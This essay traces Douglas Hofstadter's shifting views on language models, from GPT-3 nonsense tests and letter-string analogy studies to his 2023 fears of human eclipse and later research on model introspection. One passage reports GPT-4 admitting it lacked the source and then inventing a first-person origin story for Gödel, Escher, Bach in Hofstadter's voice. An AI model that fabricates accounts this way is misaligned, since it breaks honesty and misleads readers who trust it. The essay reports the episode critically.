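
Hofstadter's forecast has done badly. By 2022 he was writing that neural networks translate "highly idiomatic passages in a split second". In a later essay, *Wacky Jabber* in Inference Review, he conceded that translation programs had "improved by leaps and bounds" (quoted in Mind Matters), though he still enjoyed feeding them nonsense. In 2026 language models translate everyday prose well. Many can also search the web, read Chinese pages and use what they find, as he did with the South Study phrase. The improvement came partly from better network designs,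 but also from far more text and far larger networks, so his friend's guess was closer than his own. If good translation requires ideas, the models may have some.

Hofstadter had set a much higher standard, which few human translators could meet. He would concede defeat when a translation engine produced an artistic, witty novel in rhyming English verse.

### "Cluelessly clueless"

Hofstadter published the second test in The Economist in June 2022, under the title *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. He began by calling the achievements of neural networks astonishing, and said he had never expected or wished to see any of them in his lifetime. But some cognitive scientists were suggesting that machines were close to becoming conscious, and he wanted to explain why he disagreed.

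He and a colleague, David Bender, invented absurd questions for GPT-3, and he published nine of them with its answers. GPT-3 gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the record for walking across the English Channel. According to its other answers, Egypt's second trip across the Golden Gate Bridge was on 13 October 2017, fried eggs typically have toast and fruit for breakfast, and President Obama does not have a prime number of friends "because he is not ...".

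Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He inferred that there were no concepts behind the words, only an enormous amount of absorbed text. He thought most users never noticed this because they asked questions whose answers were already in that text. The text had no answer to his question about dropping a grain of salt on the Andromeda galaxy, and GPT-3 responded with nonsense.

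He allowed that networks combining language with sight, hearing and physical action might eventually form flexible concepts and recognise absurd questions. Consciousness would also require self-knowledge, which he put at least decades away. He asked readers not to hold him to this, because his record at predicting the future was not "particularly impressive".

Hofstadter concluded too quickly from GPT-3's silly answers that it lacked concepts. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and in most text an answer follows a question. It might have answered confidently because it didn't register that a question was absurd, or because an answer was the most likely continuation. If the questions came in a single session, as the essay implied, each silly answer also became part of the text that GPT-3 was continuing, which made another silly answer more likely. One way to distinguish between these explanations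 is to tell the model that it may reject a question.

### Permission to object

In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, LessWrong user rictic described prompting GPT-3 to answer real questions and reply "yo be real" to nonsense. Rictic flipped a coin to decide which kind to ask next, and published the first and only attempt. GPT-3 reliably distinguished Hofstadter and Bender's questions from sensible ones. Rictic also noted that one of the nine questions was less absurd than it looked, because a Sudanese refugee walked nearly the whole way across the English Channel in 2015, through the tunnel.

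Ernest Davis, who had reviewed GEB in the 1990s, suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) added "I don't know" as a third option and asked odd but meaningful questions. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets, and whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether a person can put a tomato on top of a driver's license. Based on a very small sample, Davis thought GPT-3 was doing better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

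A commenter on rictic's post made a good argument for Hofstadter's side, based on how rare nonsense questions are. Suppose only one question in 10,000 is nonsense. To be 80 per cent sure that a given question is nonsense, a reader needs evidence that favours this by about 40,000 to 1. Someone who knows what Egypt and bridges are has that evidence at once. But rictic warned GPT-3 in the prompt that nonsense was coming. If the warning raises the starting chance to one in three, evidence of 8 to 1 is enough, and a crude clue such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing in the same sentence might provide it. Contrary to what Hofstadter had inferred, the rerun showed that GPT-3 had some information about which questions were absurd, but it did not show much understanding of bridges.

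That defence did not help for long. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six months after the essay, and commenters on the same post reported that it got Hofstadter's examples right without any warning, which was the harder test by the commenter's own reasoning.

Language models still fail to reject some nonsense when it is better disguised. In a 2026 benchmark, the model-comparison site Arena tested models with 100 questions that used real terms from law, medicine, finance, physics and software in plausible but meaningless ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91 per cent of them, though it was also one of the three models that graded the answers. GPT-5.4 rejected 48 per cent, and some models only 2 per cent. Extra reasoning often made the results worse, perhaps because developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they get. Larger models did not always do better. A Qwen model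 with 397 billion weights rejected 78 per cent of the questions, while a DeepSeek model with 685 billion rejected 13 per cent. Arena concluded that developers can train a model to reject nonsense.

A model may also know a subject fairly well and still accept a false statement about it. In *Quantum-Audit* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro scored 81.4 per cent on open questions about quantum computing, but only 64.9 per cent on questions that required it to reject a false premise.

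The most direct evidence comes from the models' internal activity. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave eleven models impossible problems in mathematics and programming, such as finding the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. The models often gave an answer anyway. But before a model began its answer, one pattern in its internal activity separated impossible problems from possible ones with an average score of 0.939, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Du and Hu could change how often four of the models objected by strengthening or weakening this pattern. The models had detected that the problems were impossible, but this often had no effect on their answers.

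False premises are harder to detect in everyday questions than in mathematics, which has strict rules. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rested on a false assumption. Five models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for spotting these assumptions, scoring between 0.50 and 0.58 on the same scale. Signals from inside the models did only moderately better. In such cases the model may contain only a faint trace of the problem.

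So Hofstadter's questions could not show that GPT-3 had no concepts. His complaint about inflexible concepts is better supported by later evidence. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared ordinary riddles with questions that look like riddles but contain no trick. GPT-5.4 answered 91.1 per cent of the riddles correctly but only 43.5 per cent of the other questions, because it kept answering as if they contained a trick.

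### Letter strings in strange alphabets

Hofstadter had his own test of flexibility, the letter-string puzzles that he and Melanie Mitchell had used for Copycat. He didn't use them in either essay, but other researchers gave them to language models. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, started the argument about these tests by reporting that GPT-3 could solve such puzzles without training on them. GPT-3 beat the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of problem.

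One concern was that GPT-3's training data included many alphabets and perhaps similar puzzles. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, changed the problems slightly and found that GPT-3 did worse. Martha Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then made up new alphabets by moving between 2 and 20 letters or replacing letters with symbols. In one alphabet, b and u are swapped. If a-u-c-d becomes a-u-c-e, i-j-k-l should become i-j-k-m, as it would with the normal alphabet.

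On the simplest puzzles, across all the alphabets, people got 75.4 per cent right, GPT-3 48.8, GPT-3.5 35.0 and GPT-4 45.2. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' scores fell sharply when the alphabet changed. The gap was smaller on harder puzzles, where people and models both did poorly. With three complications at once, people got 26.0 per cent right and GPT-4 got 19.5.

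Webb, Holyoak and Lu had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that puzzles with a shuffled alphabet test counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position. They added that language models were known to count badly. They gave 120 of the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the positions without being told to, and performed about as well as people.

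Webb and colleagues admit that people don't write code to count. But a person can run a finger along the alphabet, so letting the models use code doesn't seem unfair. Trouble with counting is probably only part of the explanation, though. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in a new alphabet, and some of the simplest puzzles need little more than that.

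The scores in this dispute come from models that are now several generations old, but *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still relies on them. According to another review, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), Claude 3 matched people on a related task that mixed word meanings with strings of symbols, while GPT-4 did not. Even very small models can now solve some puzzles that use the normal alphabet. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), two such models were shown two examples and then largely solved puzzles that move the last letter forward in the alphabet. Puzzles that move the first letter back were harder, and one model got the changed letter right only 23.6 per cent of the time.

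In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition and should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. Lewis and Mitchell also followed Webb's group in counting only one answer to each letter-string puzzle as correct, but Hofstadter designed the puzzles to have several defensible answers, some deeper than others. Such scores can't show whether a model would ever produce wyz instead of xyd.

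## What changed his mind in 2023, what did he fear, and does he think the models are conscious?

In June 2022 Hofstadter thought conscious machines were at least decades away. A year later he told Amy Jo Kim that his most basic beliefs were collapsing and that AI might leave humanity behind within a few years. She posted the interview on 29 June 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The news reached a wider public through *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’*, in which the New York Times columnist David Brooks (2023) described phoning Hofstadter to ask what was going on. Hofstadter told him that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights" out of him and that he felt jittery almost every moment of the day.

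Both believers and sceptics can quote him, because that same summer he also published three essays in The Atlantic that were harsh about chatbots, and in a letter that appeared in 2025 he dismissed a reader's report that chatbots had become conscious.

### A one-way network that could think

Hofstadter described a gradual change of mind. He told Kim that certain systems had begun to give him pause perhaps twenty years earlier, and that goals he had thought unreachable "started toppling" faster and faster. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, other programs beat some of the best Go players, translation improved, and chatbots answered difficult questions in ordinary language and even wrote poetry.

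He had explained away earlier items on this list, such as chess, by deciding that they did not require thought. He could not do this with analogy, which he regards as the core of thinking. According to Brooks, he said that two years earlier AI could not reliably find the essence of a complicated situation, and that now it did so all the time. Brooks gives the example of a columnist who hears that you haven't read his column and replies that he didn't want you to read it anyway. To recognize this as "sour grapes", you have to ignore nearly everything about the situation except what it shares with the fable of the fox and the grapes.

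Hofstadter reported no new tests to support this, although a year earlier he had published nine questions and answers to show that GPT-3 was hollow. He knew that the new models still failed badly, and told Kim about a "proof" by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n is 1. But he said that such nonsense was becoming rarer, and he seems to have been more impressed by how fast the models were improving than by how good they were. In the letter-string experiments of the following year, GPT-4 did much worse than people once the alphabet changed, which suggests that he overestimated the models of 2023.

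He was most surprised by how large language models were built. They are feed-forward networks, in which each layer of units passes numbers to the next and no layer sends anything back to an earlier one. Brains have many connections that run backwards, and a strange loop has to turn back on itself too. He had also expected that nothing far simpler than a brain would match it. He said it made no sense to him that deep thinking could come out of a one-way network, "but that just shows that I'm naive".

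The one-way description is accurate for a single step, in which the model runs through its layers once and produces a token (a word or a piece of a word). But each token then becomes part of the text for the next run. A network with a hundred layers can carry out only about a hundred operations in sequence before it produces a token, but over a long answer it can carry out many thousands, and the later ones can use the results of the earlier ones. For example, a model will usually get a long multiplication wrong if it must give the product at once, but it can write out the partial products and add them up afterwards. Newer "reasoning" models write pages of such working before they answer.

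People disagree about whether this makes a loop that matters. A model holds many thousands of numbers while it works on a token, but the token it adds to the text is one choice from perhaps 100,000, or about 17 bits of information. On one view, the model is therefore like a person who forgets every thought after writing one word and has to start again from the page. Others reply that the model can reconstruct most of its earlier work from the whole page. In practice, the software also saves many of the intermediate results for earlier tokens, and the model uses them. A good deal of information therefore carries over, but it can return to an earlier layer only through the text.

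Feedback alone doesn't make a strange loop, since a thermostat has feedback too. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says that feeding a model's output tokens back into it is "just dynamical feedback". He learned from GEB when he was young that the secret of intelligence would have a lot to do with self-reference. He now thinks this was wrong, because AI outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and nobody needed to build self-reference into the networks, the chips or the training. He makes an exception for instructions that tell a model what it is, but says that intelligent behaviour doesn't require them. Models can talk about themselves because they learned to talk about everything that people write about. Similarly, a computer can run a program on that program's own code without a part built for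 the purpose.

Aaronson thinks the old ideas that turned out right were about prediction and compression. The two are closely related, because a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space by recording only where its predictions went wrong. Self-reference is famous in mathematics mainly for showing what is impossible, as in Gödel's theorem, and he points out that nobody needs it to write axioms or build a computer.

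This is a good argument against anyone who thought engineers would have to design a strange loop to get intelligence. It is less damaging to GEB, whose main example is a system that acquired self-reference even though its designers had tried to keep it out. A model that can discuss itself without anyone having planned it fits that example rather well. Aaronson anticipates this reply and asks whether anybody who hadn't grown up on GEB would find it a useful way to think about language models. GEB would be useful if a model had an accurate picture of itself and that picture affected what it did. Aaronson makes no claim about consciousness, but allows that Hofstadter may be right to connect it with self-reference.

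### Eclipse

In the interview, Hofstadter returned most often to the fear that something far more intelligent would eclipse humanity. GPT-4 could do in about a second what took him an hour, and it knew vastly more. It still made too many mistakes for him to call it more intelligent than people, but he thought this might change very soon. Part of him thought it would take five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea. He expected that once machines surpassed us, we would understand them no better than cockroaches understand us.

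Hofstadter told Kim that a handover to successors "might be okay" if it took hundreds of years. At Stanford he had asked who "we" will be in 2093. In an email interview that Horgan (2025) published as *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, he recalled that the question began as an essay of about 1993, with the date 2493. He was now wondering whether to change the date again, to 2033.

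He told Kim that it was "certainly conceivable" that AI systems would destroy humanity, but he gave no probability and did not describe how it might happen. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) counted him among the "AI doomers" and reported that he felt humanity would soon be "rightfully obsolete". He had been more hesitant, saying he did not want to say that people deserve to be eclipsed, though it "almost feels that way", because people forget and confuse things and contradict themselves all the time.

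That remark reflects a fear he had already expressed at Google in 2014, that the human mind would prove shallow. By 2023 he half believed it. The success of one-way networks made him feel that the mind was perhaps not as complex as he had imagined when he wrote his books, and he felt diminished. But their success doesn't imply that the mind is simpler than he thought. He had himself pointed out that Deep Blue's victory explained nothing about how Kasparov understood a chessboard. Likewise, a network's ability to write good prose need not explain how people write it.

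When a listener asked what moment in history had similarly terrified clever people, he immediately answered "Fire", and added that we might already have set the forest alight. The only remedy he offered was caution. Two years later he was no less worried. He told Horgan that humanity was like a driver who hits thick fog and accelerates for fun, and that a singularity was "very possible".

Some of his other fears did not depend on superintelligence. In his July 2023 Atlantic article, *Learn a Foreign Language Before It's Too Late*, he still called a runaway intelligence explosion the scariest aspect of AI, but he wrote mainly about translation software. After a friend in Italy died, Hofstadter had spent hours with a dictionary writing to the family in Italian, two or three times as long as he would have needed in English. He felt the words were really his. He compared letting a program do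 it to landing on Everest by helicopter, and thought it quite likely that people would stop learning foreign languages. In 2018 he had complained that Google Translate was shallow. He still found its prose soulless in 2023, but his fear assumed that translation software was fairly good, or it would not tempt people to give up learning languages.

### From meaning to consciousness

Kim asked him which ideas in GEB were most relevant to people now entering AI, and he returned to the question of what gives a symbol meaning. He said it was "misleading and misled" to hold that everything a chatbot produces is inherently meaningless. He felt obliged to grant that ChatGPT's words had meaning because they corresponded to things in the world a great deal of the time. He then reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this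 a slippery slope and said that we don't know where on it we are.

The first step comes from GEB, and only the evidence for it was new. The next is weaker because, by the same test, the strings of GEB's toy addition system have meaning, and nobody supposes that the system thinks. Hofstadter needs to identify some further ability that a thinker has and the addition system lacks. The obvious candidate is the one he described to Brooks, finding the essence of a situation. The last step depends on his view that consciousness comes in degrees, with a little in a bee and progressively more in a dog, an infant and an adult. A reader who believes that a lot of human thinking is unconscious can accept the earlier steps and reject this one.

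Hofstadter did not say outright that ChatGPT was conscious, but he worried that real selves were beginning to appear in chatbots. He sensed no "I" in a pharmacy's telephone robot that says "gotcha" as if it had understood. The newer chatbots seemed to him to have something more, and he told Brooks that it would soon be hard to call such a machine totally unconscious.

Brooks objected that chatbots were "piggybacking on human thought". People learn about the world through experience and put some of what they learn into words, and the machine recombines the words without having had the experience. That fairly describes how language models learn, at least at first. But Hofstadter's test is whether a system's words correspond to the world, and GEB had held that it doesn't matter how the correspondence came about. Brooks ended his column believing his own view "a lot less fervently" than he had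 the week before.

Melanie Mitchell disagrees with Hofstadter about the evidence. In an interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she says that dealing with novelty requires something like models of the world, including analogy, and that she doesn't think language models have that capacity yet. She is agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body. She is frustrated that famous people describe AI systems as sentient or scheming and that politicians make policy on that basis. She was not answering Hofstadter, but if she is right, he concluded too early that the models think. Her view in Quanta Magazine that AI is an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms is easier to reconcile with his argument, which requires that the models think, but not necessarily as humans do.

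### "A travesty from top to bottom"

In *Generative AI Should Not Replace Thinking at My University*, published a week before Kim posted the interview, Hofstadter (2023) attacked an Indiana University email that encouraged staff to use chatbots for tasks such as syllabuses, reviews and correspondence. He called chatbots "a grave menace to our entire culture and society" and wrote that, as far as he could tell, they had not understood anything the way an intelligent human being would.

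On 8 July, between the interview and Brooks's column, he published a second essay in The Atlantic, *Gödel, Escher, Bach, and AI* (2023). It concerns a reader, Sami Al-Suwailem, who wanted to post the story of how GEB came about and asked GPT-4 to write it in the first person, to save Hofstadter the trouble. GPT-4 replied that it could not access specific books, but it still wrote the piece. In its version, the young Hofstadter studied Gödel, Escher and Bach, noticed a common thread, and wrote GEB out of a "passion for uncovering hidden connections".

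GPT-4's account of how Hofstadter came to write *Gödel, Escher, Bach* was wrong in almost every detail. At fourteen, Hofstadter had come across a paperback about Gödel's proof and felt that it had something to do with the mystery of the self. In 1972, during a long car trip, he wrote a friend a 32-page letter on the subject. The first manuscript that grew out of it did not mention Bach or contain any pictures by Escher. He added Bach after calling one of his dialogues a fugue on a whim, and Escher after his father said that the book needed pictures. GPT-4 had apparently made up a plausible origin based on the finished book. Hofstadter called the text "a travesty from top to bottom" and warned that if people came to treat such systems as reliable authorities, it would undermine the very nature of truth.

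The episode is good evidence for that warning, because GPT-4 wrote that it lacked the source and then made up memories in Hofstadter's voice. It is weaker evidence about whether GPT-4 thinks, because a human ghostwriter who hadn't read Hofstadter's preface might have made similar guesses.

He published all this within a few weeks, so he can't simply have changed his mind and then changed it back. Some of the apparent conflict disappears on a closer reading. When Hofstadter wrote that language models "do not think up original ideas", he did not quite deny that they have ideas. The charge that they lack original ideas has since become hard to maintain, given the AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics that Mitchell discusses in the Quanta conversation. When he denied that they understand as people do, he left room for some other way of understanding. But in the essay on foreign languages he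 also wrote that the machines "have no inner life of their own", which contradicts the argument he gave Kim. He seems to have had an argument that the models think, but also a strong impression, whenever he read their prose, that no one was behind it.

A reader sent Hofstadter chatbot conversations as proof of consciousness. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published Hofstadter's reply in a blog post, *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* dates the post to 9 July 2025, less than three weeks after Hofstadter told Horgan that he was very frightened. Hofstadter wrote that he had received dozens of similar emails in the past year or two, all treating recursion as a holy grail and full of formulas such as "Alignment x Love = Awakening". He asked what it could possibly mean to multiply trust by recognition. He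 thought the chatbots were recycling science fiction about conscious robots, blamed the Eliza effect, and found nothing in the passages that resembled genuine thinking.

Most of this is compatible with the interview. He granted that ChatGPT's words had meaning because they corresponded to things in the world, and "Alignment x Love" doesn't correspond to anything. The people who wrote to him had also probably steered the conversations, as in Mitchell's cautionary tale in Quanta about a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements by its questioners.

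The letter does set a higher standard in one respect. Hofstadter wrote that being an "I" is about having experiences in the physical world, and he listed suffering, joy, curiosity, humour and the fear of death. His 2023 argument required none of these, though it was only an argument for "some degree" of consciousness, far less than a full "I". He also enclosed one of his old pieces, about an imaginary program called AMT, to show what kind of conversation would persuade him. He noted that the piece was in the training data of every chatbot his reader was using. This makes it unreliable as a test, because a model that talked like AMT might have learned to do so from the piece itself.

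### Do the models know themselves?

In his 2022 essay for The Economist, Hofstadter set another standard for consciousness, part of which is easier to test. He wrote that a conscious system would have to know its own behaviour, predilections, strengths and weaknesses as well as you or I know ours.

A model's own account of itself is poor evidence for this. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Alexis Hunt describes asking a model why it had used a Russian word in an answer. Its answer was that this was probably a glitch known to occur in multilingual models. The model could have based that answer on articles about language models, without any access to what had happened inside it.

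Experimenters try to avoid the problem by giving a model a trait or thought that it can't have read about. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky economic choices without labelling them as risky. Afterwards the models described themselves as inclined to take risks, which is close to knowing one's own predilections. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) recorded the pattern of internal activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. False alarms were very rare when Lindsey had added nothing, so the model was not just guessing.

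These results are hard to explain if models only repeat what people have written about AI. They also fall far short of Hofstadter's condition, since a person who noticed only one in five of their thoughts would seem very unwell. But Hunt doubts that people know themselves as well as they assume, and suggests that we may make up some of our introspection too. Some people can't form mental images, and it took a very long time for anyone in Western culture to coin a word for this, perhaps because each of us knows only our own inner life.
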